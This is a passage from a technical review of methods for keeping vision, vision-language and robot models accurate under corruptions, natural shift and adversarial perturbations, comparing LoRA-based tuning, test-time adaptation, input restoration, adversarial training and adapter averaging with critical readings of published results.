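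VeRA learned almost nothing. Muller and colleagues blame the small dataset and short training (about 80 steps), but a low learning rate is at least as likely a cause, as in the mathematics tests by Yin and colleagues. They trained all seven PEFT variants at a learning rate of 0.0001, at most a fortieth of the rates that Kopiczko and colleagues had used for VeRA. The result is a good reason not to train VeRA with settings designed for LoRA, but it doesn't show that VeRA can't learn a voice.

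The choice of layers to update mattered here too. Applying LoRA only to the attention layers of the decoder, which generates the text, left 24.21% error, and training all 906 million decoder parameters instead left 22.96%. Adding LoRA to the attention layers of the encoder, which processes the sound, reduced the error to 14.05%, and adding the feed-forward layers reduced it to 12.09%. As with the moved camera, most of the gain came from changing how the model represents its input.

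The error was 22.5% with 5 minutes of speech, 18.9% with 10 minutes and 14.2% with 30. If every run made five passes through the data, the smaller samples also had far fewer training steps, so training longer on the 5 minutes of speech might lower the error.

Muller and colleagues tested the adapters on this man's speech but not on typical speech. In a different experiment, they tuned another recogniser, Qwen3-ASR, on 10,000 spoken commands from people with Parkinson's disease. At the worst checkpoint, its error had risen from 7.2% to 29.7% on ordinary Hungarian and from 43.6% to 72.4% on the stroke patient's speech. Tuning on one speech disorder can evidently make a model worse at recognising another, as well as typical speech. Keeping each patient's adapter separate from the shared model protects other users, but only if the software loads the right adapter.

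### Which shifts allow a small correction

FTM can only apply the same scale and offset to all tokens, so it should work best when a shift moves the features in a similar way in every image. Suppose a shift changes one feature by 3, 3, 2 and 4 in four tokens. Subtracting the average change of 3 removes 95% of the total squared change. If the changes are instead 3, −3, 2 and −4, the average is −0.5, and subtracting it removes less than 3%.

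Piórczyński, Masarczyk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Representation-Based Test-Time Adaptation for Multimodal LLMs*, measured this for 15 common image corruptions in three models that answer written questions about photographs. Write $\delta_{it}$ for the change in token $t$ of image $i$, $\mu$ for the average change, $\mu_t$ for the average at position $t$ and $m_i$ for the average within image $i$. Then each change splits into four parts:

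$$\delta_{it} = \mu + (\mu_t - \mu) + (m_i - \mu) + (\delta_{it} - \mu_t - m_i + \mu)$$

A single offset can remove only the first part. The last part, which varies between tokens in the same image, made up most of the total squared change at every layer tested. The directions of the changes were also almost unrelated across images.

Piórczyński and colleagues then tested whether the damage from Gaussian noise was limited to a small part of the features. At the encoder's last block, they replaced some of the noisy features with clean ones from the same image. No small subset accounted for the damage, since recovering half of the lost accuracy required replacing about a third of all patches, or 60% of all feature dimensions.

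A small set of trained parameters might still repair damage that isn't confined to a small subset of features, since FTM's 4,096 parameters alter every feature of every token. The damage also varies from token to token, which matters more for PEFT but still doesn't rule out labelled tuning. The corrections in this study tried to recover the clean features, whereas labelled tuning only has to produce the right answer and can do so with different features. The corrections also treated each token separately, whereas LoRA in several encoder layers can change how the model combines information from different patches.

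Guo and colleagues provide direct evidence that labelled tuning can overcome noise. Training with altered images raised success from 51.4% to 93.8% under Gaussian image noise, and from 20.8% to 93.8% with dead pixels. However, their method wasn't limited to a scale and an offset, and LIBERO's scenes vary much less than ordinary photographs.

Their results for movement errors fit the idea of a shared displacement. Success rose by 19.3 points when the robot's movements had a constant bias, compared with 4.6 points when they had random Gaussian errors. A model can learn to compensate for a constant bias, but it can't predict the next random error.

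Moving the camera may also shift the features in a fairly consistent way, which would explain FTM's success. This is a guess, because Li and colleagues didn't split the viewpoint shift into shared and token-specific parts. Measuring both parts on images from the old and new cameras would test it.

### Adapting to unlabelled images

In test-time adaptation, the model adjusts to the inputs it meets in use, without any labels. The method that Piórczyński and colleagues tested first records the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of each feature on clean images. It then estimates the same statistics from the corrupted images as they arrive, and maps each feature $x$ to

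$$T(x) = \mu_{\text{clean}} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{clean}}}{\sigma_{\text{corrupted}}}(x - \mu_{\text{corrupted}})$$

This is a scale and an offset, as in FTM, but they come from feature statistics instead of from training on demonstrations. They can also differ between token positions.

The correction worked well for a simple classifier that recognised five types of scene from the average of an image's tokens. Corruption lowered the classifier's accuracy from 94.5% to 57.6%, and the correction raised it to 84.0%. Averaging cancels much of the damage that differs between tokens and leaves the shared part, which an offset can remove. RobustEndoCLIP's update also acts on pooled features, which may be one reason such a small change could help.

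The method hardly helped the full question-answering models, which read every token separately. Corruption had lowered their accuracy by 8.1 to 12.3 points, and the better of two versions of the method recovered 1.0 to 1.6. The largest gain, 5.7 points, was for altered contrast, which affects the whole image evenly. Accuracy fell by 1.1 points under JPEG compression, which damages fine local detail, and by 1.3 points on brightened images. Brightening had done little harm before the correction, so the method can reduce accuracy when there is little to correct.

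A small neural network recovered at most about a quarter of the lost accuracy, even though it was trained on matching clean and corrupted tokens, which no real test-time method would have. All three models have only 2 to 4 billion parameters, so larger models might behave differently. The test also had only 765 questions.

Methods that update a model's weights without labels have another problem, because they learn from their own predictions. *Local Margin Restoration for Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies this in CLIP, updating only the scales and offsets of the image encoder's normalisation layers. A common approach trains the model to be more confident in its top answer, which strengthens any mistake. The blurred dog from the first section had similarities of 0.25 to "cat", 0.24 to "dog" and 0.22 to "fox", so raising confidence in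 "cat" lowers the probability of the correct answer.

Their method instead protects every class whose score is within a small distance of the top score. With a distance of 0.02, it would keep both "cat" and "dog" and separate them from "fox". This doesn't determine which of the two is right, but it avoids discarding the correct one. The model can also come to favour a few classes and eventually give almost every image one of those labels. To prevent this, the method weakens the updates for classes the model has already predicted often. Huang and colleagues report higher accuracy than earlier test-time methods on ImageNet-C and on natural shifts.

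### Restoring the image first

Another option is to repair the model's input without changing the model. Guarnizo Orjuela, Scappatura and colleagues (2026) did this in *Improving Robustness of Vision-Language-Action Models by Restoring Corrupted Visual Inputs* by placing a separate network, the Corruption Restoration Transformer (CRT), between the camera and the robot model. CRT can use the rest of the image to repair a damaged patch, unlike the test-time corrections that treat each token separately.

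It needs no labels for the robot's task, but it does need pairs of clean and corrupted images. The researchers ran the robot models without corruption, kept one successful run per task and corrupted the frames artificially, which gave 48,660 pairs. CRT learned to reproduce the clean image, while a second network learned to tell restored images from real ones, which pushed CRT to produce sharper detail. Training took 32 hours on one GPU for LIBERO and about 71 hours for Meta-World, a second robot benchmark. Adding CRT changed success rates as follows, with Mean-C averaged over the five corruptions tested:

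| Robot model and benchmark | Clean success | Mean-C |
|---|---|---|
| $\pi_{0.5}$, LIBERO | 90% → 89% | 56.8% → 86.2% |
| SmolVLA, LIBERO | 43% → 33% | 8.2% → 9.6% |
| SmolVLA, Meta-World | 58% → 47% | 28.2% → 38.4% |

When black lines covered half the image, CRT raised $\pi_{0.5}$'s success rate from 2% to 87%. Under Gaussian noise, CRT lowered it from 87% to 79%. The model already performed well under this noise, and CRT may have smoothed away details the model used.

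On LIBERO, the same restorer lowered $\pi_{0.5}$'s score on clean images by 1 point and SmolVLA's by 10. This loss therefore depends on how well the robot model tolerates small changes in the restored image, and an engineer would have to measure it again for each model. Running CRT only on damaged images could avoid much of the loss, as gated repair modules try to do.

The LIBERO results may also overstate how well CRT would work elsewhere, because its training images came from the same tasks as the tests. One corruption covers the centre of the image with a black square, yet $\pi_{0.5}$ succeeded in 89% of attempts after restoration. CRT must fill in the hidden pixels from what surrounds the square and from what such scenes usually contain. In an unfamiliar scene, it could fill the gap with a plausible object that isn't there.

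## Adversarial tuning and its cost in clean accuracy

Adversarial tuning usually lowers accuracy on clean images. With 4 or 16 images per class, the loss can be as small as a few percentage points, but with one image per class it can exceed the model's entire gain from tuning.

### Why the objective can lower clean accuracy

The minimax objective from the first section minimises the loss on the worst permitted version of each image. The attacker can leave the image unchanged ($\delta = 0$), so this worst-case loss is never smaller than the clean loss, and reducing it also limits the clean loss. But training can still raise the clean loss when doing so lowers the worst-case loss.

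A small invented example shows precisely how robustness and clean accuracy can conflict. Two classes, labelled +1 and −1, are equally common, and each input has two features. The first is always 0.1 times the label. The second equals the label in 90% of inputs and has the opposite sign in the other 10%. An attacker can change each feature by up to 0.2.

| Rule | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
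|---|---|---|
| Sign of the first feature | 100% | 0% |
| Sign of the second feature | 90% | 90% |

No rule can get both 100% on clean inputs and 90% under attack. The attacker can turn $(0.1,\ 1)$, which belongs to class +1, into $(-0.1,\ 1)$, which is also a clean input of class −1. Any label a rule gives $(-0.1,\ 1)$ is therefore wrong for either the clean input or the attacked one.

The conflict between accuracy and robustness is probably weaker in photographs. A change of 2/255 per pixel is hard to see and doesn't turn a dog into a cat, so a classifier that is both accurate and stable should be possible. The losses in real models are therefore more likely to come from limited training data and damage to pretrained features, such as the feature distortion described earlier, than from a conflict in the images themselves.

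### AdvCLIP-LoRA with 1, 4 and 16 images per class

For AdvCLIP-LoRA, Ghiasvand and colleagues added rank-2 LoRA to both of CLIP's encoders and trained it on attacked images. They varied $\tau$, the number of times the attack is strengthened before each LoRA update. Training attacks had a bound of 10/255, and the main test was 20-step PGD with a bound of 2/255.

They claim the method gains robustness "without sacrificing much clean accuracy". The table gives accuracies in per cent for a ViT-B/16 image encoder. The averages cover ImageNet, Caltech101 (objects), DTD (textures) and Food101.

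| Images per class | Training | ImageNet clean | ImageNet PGD | Average clean | Average PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary LoRA | 70.2 | 4.7 | 76.1 | 9.3 |
| 1 | Adversarial, $\tau=1$ | 56.0 | 17.1 | 69.5 | 14.3 |
| 1 | Adversarial, $\tau=10$ | 42.9 | 22.4 | 56.8 | 25.9 |
| 4 | Ordinary LoRA | 71.5 | 5.1 | 78.4 | 10.8 |
| 4 | Adversarial, $\tau=1$ | 67.8 | 37.7 | 76.6 | 33.9 |
| 4 | Adversarial, $\tau=10$ | 65.9 | 45.1 | 75.8 | 61.1 |
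| 16 | Ordinary LoRA | 73.4 | 5.5 | 81.6 | 12.1 |
| 16 | Adversarial, $\tau=1$ | 72.0 | 30.2 | 80.9 | 35.9 |
| 16 | Adversarial, $\tau=10$ | 67.0 | 57.6 | 78.5 | 67.6 |

The claim holds fairly well with 4 or 16 images per class, where clean accuracy drops by 0.7 to 3.1 points on average. It fails with one image per class, where the average drop is 6.5 points at $\tau=1$ and 19.3 at $\tau=10$. On ImageNet, the one-image drop is 14 points even at $\tau=1$.

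Ordinary LoRA is also a high baseline for deciding whether to tune at all, because its clean accuracy is higher than the untuned model's. In the few-shot comparison by Wang, Liu and Kong, untuned CLIP with the same encoder scored 66.75% on clean ImageNet. AdvCLIP-LoRA at $\tau=10$ reached 67.0% with 16 images per class, so adversarial tuning gave up nearly all the clean accuracy that ordinary tuning would have gained from those 16,000 labelled images. The intermediate setting $\tau=6$ looks like a better tradeoff, with 71.3% on clean ImageNet and 50.3% under PGD.

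The one-shot results may partly reflect short training. Ghiasvand and colleagues scaled the number of steps with the number of images, from 500 steps for one image per class to 8,000 for sixteen. The attack's step size also took about 300 steps to settle, more than half of a one-shot run. A longer one-shot run would separate the effect of scarce data from the effect of too little training.

The other test, the one-step FGSM attack with a bound of 10/255, is less informative. On Caltech101 with 16 images per class and $\tau=10$, accuracy was 94.3% under FGSM and 92.0% under PGD at 2/255, although FGSM could change each pixel five times as much. Every change allowed at 2/255 is also allowed at 10/255, so true worst-case accuracy at the larger bound can't exceed 92.0%. FGSM failed to find the damaging changes. A multi-step attack at 10/255 would be a much better test of a model trained at that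 bound.

The attack used in training may also be weaker than the one used in the test. As written, the algorithm averages the attack's gradient over a batch and applies one shared perturbation $\delta$, which can't do more damage than a perturbation tailored to each image. With $h_W$ for the classifier with weights $W$, and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over labelled images:

$$\max_{\delta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\mathcal{L}(h_W(x+\delta),y)\big]\ \le\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta}\mathcal{L}(h_W(x+\delta),y)\Big]$$

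Ghiasvand and colleagues prove that training approaches a stationary point, where small changes to the weights no longer reduce the loss. The proof assumes that the loss is strongly concave in the perturbation, so that each image has a single worst-case perturbation. Neural networks don't generally satisfy this assumption, and even if they did, a model at a stationary point could still be inaccurate on clean or attacked images.

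### Raising the attack strength gradually

If strong attacks overwhelm a model early in training, weak ones might be a better start. Umrajkar (2025), in *DAC-LoRA*, controls the strength with a score for how much damage an attack has left undone. For an attacked image $x$, made from the clean image $x_0$ with bound $\epsilon$, the score is

$$c(x) = \epsilon\,\|\nabla_x\mathcal{L}\|_1 - \langle x - x_0,\ \nabla_x\mathcal{L}\rangle$$

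The first term is the largest rise in loss that the bound allows if the gradient stays constant, and the second is the part of that rise the attack has already achieved. Suppose an image has two pixels, the gradient is $(3,\ -1)$, the bound is 2 and the attack has changed the pixels by $(2,\ 0)$. The score is $8 - 6 = 2$, which is the further rise in loss the attacker would get by changing the second pixel by −2.

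PGD stops as soon as the score falls below a threshold. The threshold starts at 0.1 and declines to zero, so early attacks stop after a few steps and later ones run for nearly the maximum number of steps. The loss also penalizes differences between the features of the clean and attacked versions of an image.

The next table gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack, with four images per class.

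| Dataset | Ordinary LoRA | LoRA with fixed-strength PGD | DAC-LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 | 95.2%, 29.2% | 82.6%, 61.0% | 94.2%, 72.9% |
| DTD | 63.7%, 6.7% | 37.6%, 19.5% | 55.2%, 31.4% |
| Oxford Pets | 81.0%, 10.1% | 4.8%, 3.2% | 82.0%, 44.5% |
| UCF101 (actions) | 80.4%, 4.0% | 1.1%, 1.1% | 71.9%, 37.8% |

With fixed-strength training, accuracy fell to roughly chance on the last two datasets. DAC-LoRA's gradual schedule prevented this, but it still lost 8.5 points of clean accuracy on DTD and 8.6 on UCF101, which is hard to call insignificant. Its apparent one-point gain on Oxford Pets is probably due to a misprint in the ordinary LoRA figure, which is given as 80.99%. Ghiasvand and colleagues report 89.99%, and the other ordinary LoRA figures match theirs exactly. If so, DAC-LoRA lost 8 points on Pets too.

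Umrajkar gives the bound of the test attack as 8/255 in one place and 2/255 in another, but the baseline scores are those from AdvCLIP-LoRA's experiments at 2/255, which suggests the smaller bound. If the DAC-LoRA scores used that bound as well, AdvCLIP-LoRA did better without a schedule. At $\tau=10$ with four images per class, it scored 95.0% clean and 89.4% under attack on Caltech101, and 59.6% and 44.5% on DTD. The fixed-strength baseline may therefore have collapsed more because of its settings than because it lacked a schedule.

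Even with more labels (16 images per class), DAC-LoRA's clean accuracy on DTD was 63.4%, 9 points below ordinary LoRA's. One likely reason is that its loss measures classification error only on attacked images. TRADES, the method that inspired it, measures classification error on clean images instead, and uses attacked images only to penalise differences between the model's outputs on the clean and attacked versions.

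### Limiting how far clean features move

Some methods adapt the image encoder without labels. FARE, for example, trains it to give an attacked image the features that the original CLIP gives the clean version. Khodabandeh, Afzali and colleagues (2025), in *LORE*, found that FARE lost more clean accuracy as they raised the perturbation bound used in training, with large drops at 8/255 and 10/255 and instability early in training.

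LORE keeps FARE's objective and adds a limit on how far clean features may drift. With $\phi_{\theta_0}$ for the original encoder and $\phi_\theta$ for the tuned one, the limit is

$$\|\phi_\theta(x) - \phi_{\theta_0}(x)\|^2 \ \le\ \rho\,\|\phi_{\theta_0}(x)\|^2$$

During training, a small second network sets a penalty for each image and raises it when that image's features drift past the limit $\rho$. A larger $\rho$ gives more robustness but less clean accuracy. Khodabandeh and colleagues report that this per-image penalty gave a better trade-off between robustness and clean accuracy than a fixed penalty on drift, and that $\rho = 0.1$ kept clean accuracy stable even when training used perturbations of up to 10/255.

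The limit works better in practice than its mathematical guarantee would suggest. It implies that the cosine similarity between an image and any class prompt can change by at most $2\sqrt\rho$, which is 0.63 at $\rho=0.1$. The gap between two classes can therefore change by up to $4\sqrt\rho$. In the first section's example, the similarity for dog was 0.02 higher than for cat, so the limit guarantees that lead only if $\rho$ is below 0.000025. The clean predictions survive because most features drift by less than the limit or in directions that don't change the prediction.

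LORE trained on ImageNet or a 100-class subset of it, so its results don't show whether a few images per class would be enough to learn a robust encoder within the same limit.

### GRACE and what its averages contain

Chopra, Halbe and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Robustness*, set out to improve accuracy on ordinary, shifted and attacked images together. Their method, GRACE, trains LoRA on clean and attacked images with two additions:

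- At each step it finds a small low-rank change to the weights that raises the loss, and trains the model to do well with that change in place. Layers where the loss curves more sharply get changes of higher rank.
- It penalises the volume spanned by three feature vectors for each image: the clean one, the attacked one, and one computed with the altered weights.

CLIP was tuned on ImageNet-1K, apparently on the full training set of about 1.28 million images, so these results aren't few-shot. The attack bound was 4/255 in both training and testing.

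| Version | ID | Average OOD | Average adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned CLIP | 63.3% | 57.4% | 8.8% |
| Ordinary LoRA | 72.8% | 55.0% | 8.2% |
| LoRA + volume penalty | 72.0% | 56.5% | 8.6% |
| LoRA + weight changes, without adaptive rank | 71.0% | 53.0% | 17.2% |
| LoRA + weight changes, with adaptive rank | 72.5% | 54.0% | 22.2% |
| GRACE | 74.2% | 57.0% | 22.4% |

On these figures, GRACE loses no clean accuracy compared with ordinary LoRA. The "adversarial" column averages three scores under attack with accuracy on unattacked images from ImageNet-A and a similar set. Untuned CLIP scored 0% in all three attacks and 35.3% on the unattacked images, so its column average of 8.8% comes entirely from the unattacked images. GRACE's average gain under attack is therefore larger than the column implies, at about 22 points from zero, but accuracy on the unattacked images fell from 35.3%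 to 22.7%.

The best evidence for GRACE is a comparison with TeCoA, an older objective that trains CLIP to match attacked images with the right class prompts. When applied to the same model with LoRA, TeCoA had the same adversarial average as GRACE, 22.5%, but an ID accuracy of only 60.0%. GRACE therefore loses much less clean accuracy at equal robustness. LoRA itself seems to help as well, since full fine-tuning with TeCoA reached only 52.5% ID accuracy and an adversarial average of 17.5%.

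It is less clear why GRACE works. Its penalty is based on the volume spanned by three vectors, which are the clean features, the attacked features and the features from the altered weights. That volume is zero whenever the vectors lie in one plane, even if they point in very different directions. For example, if the clean features equal those from the altered weights, the penalty is zero whatever the attacked features are. The penalty therefore can't ensure that all three agree, which is what Chopra and colleagues intend it to do.

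They also argue that adversarial methods lose zero-shot accuracy because they move the weights too far from their pretrained values, but two of their own results don't fit this explanation and suggest that the training objective matters more here. Ordinary full fine-tuning moved the weights by 38% of their original norm and lost 2 points of zero-shot accuracy across eight other datasets. PMG-AFT, an adversarial method, moved them by only 13% and lost 14 points.

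### Where robustness sits in the network

Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes VLMs Robust?*, looked for the layers responsible for FARE's robustness. They replaced the parts of standard CLIP with those of a FARE model, from the input onwards. On Caltech256, a set of object photographs, standard CLIP scored 0% under attack. Replacing the first layer, which turns image patches into vectors, raised this to 55.0%. Replacing the first attention layer as well raised it to 80.7%, and later layers added little.

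In the FARE model, the first layer had come to suppress fine detail, where much adversarial noise lies, and the output of the first attention layer barely depended on the image. That layer's outputs for random photographs had an average cosine similarity of 0.95 to its output for a plain white image, compared with 0.37 in standard CLIP.

The effect of the deeper layers depended on the test data. On ImageNet, which FARE had trained on, replacing the early layers raised robustness and lowered clean accuracy. On Flowers102 and other unfamiliar datasets, replacing further layers gradually lowered both. Changing the early layers therefore still involves a trade-off, but changing the deeper ones seems to harm generalisation without adding much robustness.

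The method built on this finding, R-Adapt, leaves all of CLIP's weights frozen. It smooths the input image with a Gaussian filter and replaces the output $h$ of the first attention layer with

$$\hat h = \alpha A + \beta h$$

Here $A$ (the "anchor", not LoRA's $A$) is a matrix that is the same for every image. Information about the image still reaches later layers through the connection that bypasses the attention layer. The simplest version takes $A$ from CLIP's response to a white image and needs no training. The strongest, R-Adapt+, trains $A$ on attacked versions of 2,000 ImageNet images (about two per class), with $\alpha=0.8$ and $\beta=0.2$, and uses the same anchor for every dataset. The table gives averages over 16 datasets, with attacks bounded at 4/255. APGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size.

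| Model | Clean | PGD | APGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 69.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA | 49.6% | 48.4% | 48.2% |
| FARE | 56.2% | 53.7% | 52.8% |
| R-Adapt, no training | 66.2% | 39.2% | 48.4% |
| R-Adapt+ | 67.0% | 53.5% | 57.2% |

R-Adapt+ lost an average of 2.8 points of clean accuracy, compared with 13.6 for FARE. It lost about 1 point on Caltech256 but about 10 on Food101. Under whichever attack damaged each model more, R-Adapt+ and FARE were almost equally robust (53.5% and 52.8%). By the same measure, the untrained version of R-Adapt+ is less robust than TeCoA. Nie and colleagues say it is slightly more robust, but they base this on APGD alone.

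The robust accuracies look too high. FARE lost only 3.4 points under APGD here, but in tests by Chopra and colleagues, with the same kind of attack and the same bound, it fell from 44.7% to 19.0% across eight datasets. Differences in the CLIP model and datasets seem unlikely to explain a gap this large, and the attack settings are a more plausible cause. It is also surprising that smoothing the image alone raised Caltech256 accuracy under attack from 0% to 57.5%, because an attacker who knows about the filter can choose smoother perturbations. R-Adapt should be tested independently with stronger attacks, run through the filter and the anchor, before anyone relies on it for security.

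For LoRA, the obvious experiment is to restrict adversarial tuning to the first block or two. In Wang, Liu and Kong's comparison on natural shifts, by contrast, CLIP did best with the last four blocks trained.

### Robustness to attacks, natural shifts and corruptions

Making a model resist attacks doesn't reliably make it more accurate under other shifts, and can make it less accurate. The detailed results from Chopra and colleagues show this for natural shifts. Only the second column involves an attack.

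| Model | ImageNet | ImageNet, attacked | V2 | Sketch | R | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned CLIP | 63.35% | 0.00% | 56.48% | 41.44% | 68.83% | 32.69% |
| Full fine-tuning | 74.86% | 0.00% | 63.75% | 43.34% | 60.85% | 22.47% |
| TeCoA | 52.54% | 24.40% | 41.10% | 25.89% | 44.54% | 5.11% |
| FARE | 47.38% | 13.94% | 39.00% | 28.63% | 47.79% | 5.97% |
| GRACE | 74.21% | 25.44% | 62.60% | 42.11% | 58.53% | 20.02% |

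TeCoA gained 24 points under attack and lost between 15 and 28 on each natural shift. GRACE had slightly more robustness to attack and stayed within 2.5 points of full fine-tuning on all four. Its average OOD score hides a fall of 10 points on ImageNet-R relative to untuned CLIP, but most of that fall also occurs with ordinary fine-tuning. The large losses under TeCoA and FARE therefore come from how those methods train, and resistance to attack doesn't make them inevitable. (Some methods even use adversarial perturbations to improve accuracy under natural shift.)

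Khodabandeh and colleagues report that LORE is effective out of distribution, comparing it mainly with FARE. Outperforming FARE is weak evidence of this if FARE usually falls as far below untuned CLIP as it does in this table.

The early-layer findings suggest that whether adversarial tuning helps against corruptions depends on the type of corruption. A model that ignores fine detail should cope better with pixel noise, which hurt RobustMedCLIP badly. It has no such advantage under defocus or motion blur, which remove fine detail before the model sees the image, and it may do worse if it has discarded cues that the blur left intact. Smoke and fog change large areas of the image by far more than 2/255, so there is little reason to expect training against tiny changes to protect against them. These are predictions from the mechanism, not measured results, and Mean-C would test them poorly because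 gains on noise could cancel losses on blur.

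## Ways to keep clean accuracy while adapting

Tuning does harm when it changes features that already led to correct predictions. An engineer can limit this harm by shrinking the update after training, averaging several updates, varying the update with the input, or training the adapted features to resemble those of clean images. Shrinking and averaging take little compute, and Roschkowski tested both with 2 to 16 images per class. The other two approaches have brought larger gains under corruption, but with much more training data.

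### Scaling an update after training

WiSE-FT, which Wortsman and colleagues introduced in 2022, averages the weights of the original CLIP model, $\theta_0$, with those of a fully fine-tuned copy, $\theta_1$:

$$\theta_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_1$$

Setting $\alpha = 0$ gives the original model, and $\alpha = 1$ gives the tuned one. According to Roschkowski, values in between give a favourable trade-off between ID and OOD accuracy.

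For a frozen matrix with an added update, the tuned weights are $W_0 + \Delta W$, so the average becomes

$$(1-\alpha)W_0 + \alpha(W_0 + \Delta W) = W_0 + \alpha\,\Delta W$$

The engineer only has to multiply the update by $\alpha$, either before merging it or while the model runs. In LoRA, this means multiplying either $A$ or $B$, since multiplying both would scale the update by $\alpha^2$. In VeRA, it means multiplying the vector $b$.

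In an invented example, a classifier with two classes uses its weights to compute the first class's score minus the second's. The weights start at $W_0 = (3,\ -1)$, and tuning adds $\Delta W = (-4,\ 4)$. All three test images belong to the first class, so the classifier is correct when the score difference is positive.

| $\alpha$ | Weights | Image (0, 1) | Image (1, 0) | Image (−1, 1) | Correct |
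|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (3, −1) | −1 | 3 | −4 | 1 of 3 |
| 0.3 | (1.8, 0.2) | 0.2 | 1.8 | −1.6 | 2 of 3 |
| 0.6 | (0.6, 1.4) | 1.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 3 of 3 |
| 1 | (−1, 3) | 3 | −1 | 4 | 2 of 3 |

Full-strength tuning corrects two images but misclassifies one that the original model got right, while $\alpha = 0.6$ gets all three right. Each lead changes linearly with $\alpha$, so an image that both the original and the tuned model classify correctly stays correct at every value in between. With two classes, an image that both get wrong also stays wrong, so interpolation can help only on images where the two models disagree.

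This reasoning holds exactly for an update to the last linear layer, like RobustEndoCLIP's. When updates in many layers interact, the averaged model can be better or worse than both the models it came from. Interpolation also depends on the original model being good. On CholecT50, untuned SurgVLP had a Mean-C of only 12.57%, so moving RobustEndoCLIP back towards it would probably lose more than it saved.

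### Choosing the scale

CLIP-Adapter, the method that Roschkowski builds on, scales features instead of weights. A small network after the image encoder computes a correction $a$ to the image vector $x$, and the residual ratio $r$ sets how much of the correction to use:

$$f = \frac{x + r\,a}{\|x + r\,a\|}$$

$r$ is usually 1 during training, and the engineer lowers it afterwards. Roschkowski's average in-distribution accuracies over 11 datasets show how much the choice of $r$ matters for CLIP.

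| Images per class | $r=0.3$ | $r=0.6$ | $r=0.9$ | $r$ chosen on validation data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 68.5% | 67.6% | 65.9% | 69.4% |
| 4 | 71.5% | 71.6% | 70.3% | 72.6% |
| 8 | 73.7% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 75.3% |
| 16 | 75.8% | 77.0% | 76.5% | 77.7% |

The smallest of the three fixed corrections worked best with two images per class, but a larger one worked better with 16, presumably because the adapter had learned more useful information. Under natural shift, too high a ratio often left CLIP less accurate than before tuning.

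The engineer shouldn't choose $r$ or $\alpha$ on the shifted test images, because the reported result would then be the best of several tries. Held-out clean images can be used instead, but they can't be used to measure a loss under shift, and in a two-shot task, holding out one image per class would use half the labeled images.

Fixing $\alpha$ in advance, at 0.5 for example, avoids the problem but loses some accuracy. The engineer could instead hold out a few of the labelled images in turn and average the results, or use the gF1 score described earlier, which relies on public web images to choose a checkpoint. With several kinds of shifted data, the engineer can fairly choose $\alpha$ on some and report results on the others.

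### Averaging several adapters

R-Adapter, the 2024 method of Kim, Jeong and colleagues, combines several forms of averaging in one training run. It switches adapters off at random during training, keeps a running average of their weights, and scales the result down at the end. (It has no connection to R-Adapt, in which Nie and colleagues replace an attention layer's output to resist attacks.)

Soup-Adapters averages separately trained adapters instead. Roschkowski usually trained eight, each with its own random seed, learning rate, hidden-layer size and image augmentation, and averaged their outputs:

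$$a = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} a_j$$

If each adapter's output consists of a useful correction that all the adapters share and an independent error, averaging eight outputs keeps the useful part and cuts the variance of the error to one eighth. Averaging also makes the correction smaller, so it could simply have the same effect as lowering $r$. However, when Roschkowski chose $r$ on validation data for both, the averaged adapter still beat the single ones by 0.7 to 1.0 points, which suggests that averaging does more than that. The averaged adapter was also less sensitive to a bad choice of $r$. With two images per class, using $r=0.9$ instead of the best value, a single adapter lost 3.5 points and the averaged one lost 2.0.

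The next table gives ImageNet accuracy with four images per class. Each pair lists ID accuracy first, then average accuracy over ImageNet-V2, Sketch, A and R.

| Model | Before tuning | Single adapter | Soup-Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 63.5%, 49.8% | 64.7%, 48.6% | 65.9%, 49.6% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 68.5%, 59.5% | 69.9%, 58.7% | 70.9%, 59.6% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 75.6%, 72.0% | 76.6%, 70.7% | 77.7%, 71.8% |
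| DINOv2 ViT-B/14 | 72.2%, 64.6% | 73.8%, 62.8% | 74.9%, 64.6% |

(DINOv2 has no text encoder, so its baseline compares each image with the average features of the labelled examples.)

A single adapter raised ID accuracy and lowered OOD accuracy in every row. Averaging roughly doubled the ID gain for CLIP and brought OOD accuracy back to within 0.3 points of the untuned level. The OOD averages combine gains on ImageNet-V2 with losses elsewhere. On ImageNet-R, the averaged adapter scored below the baseline for all eight models Roschkowski tested.

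Three or four adapters provided much of the benefit, and in his test the benefit had levelled off by ten. Training several is practical because the backbone stays frozen. Deliberate attacks need a separate defence because, as Chopra and colleagues point out, fine-tuning methods that preserve in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy leave models vulnerable to them.

### Selecting parts of a LoRA update for each image

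A fixed update applies the same correction to a clean photograph, a noisy one and a rainy one. Lee, Gwon and colleagues (2025), in *GaRA-SAM*, use only part of a LoRA update for each image. They write the update as a sum of rank-1 terms, each with its own switch:

$$\Delta W(x) = \sum_i z_i(x)\, b_i a_i^\top, \qquad z_i(x) \in \{0, 1\}$$

Here $b_i$ is a column of LoRA's $B$ and $a_i$ is a row of its $A$. A small gating network sets the switches based on the image's intermediate features. If all the switches are 0, the layer computes $W_0x$, as it did before tuning. Each adapter has two sets of terms, one of 16 and one of 256, and another gate selects which set to use. A switch that jumps between 0 and 1 has no useful gradient, so training uses the 0 or 1 values to compute the output and a smooth approximation to compute the gradient.

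Lee and colleagues put these adapters in the image encoder of SAM, a general segmentation model, and trained them on images with 15 synthetic corruptions. The table shows percentage IoU on LVIS, one of the training datasets, when the user marks an object with points. RobustSAM is an earlier method that learns to make the features of a corrupted image resemble those of its clean version.

| Method | Clean | Corrupted | Gap |
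|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned SAM | 70.1 | 65.0 | 5.1 |
| RobustSAM | 77.2 | 72.7 | 4.5 |
| LoRA, rank 128 | 80.6 | 75.6 | 5.0 |
| LoRA, rank 256 | 78.5 | 73.4 | 5.1 |
| GaRA-SAM | 81.3 | 77.0 | 4.3 |

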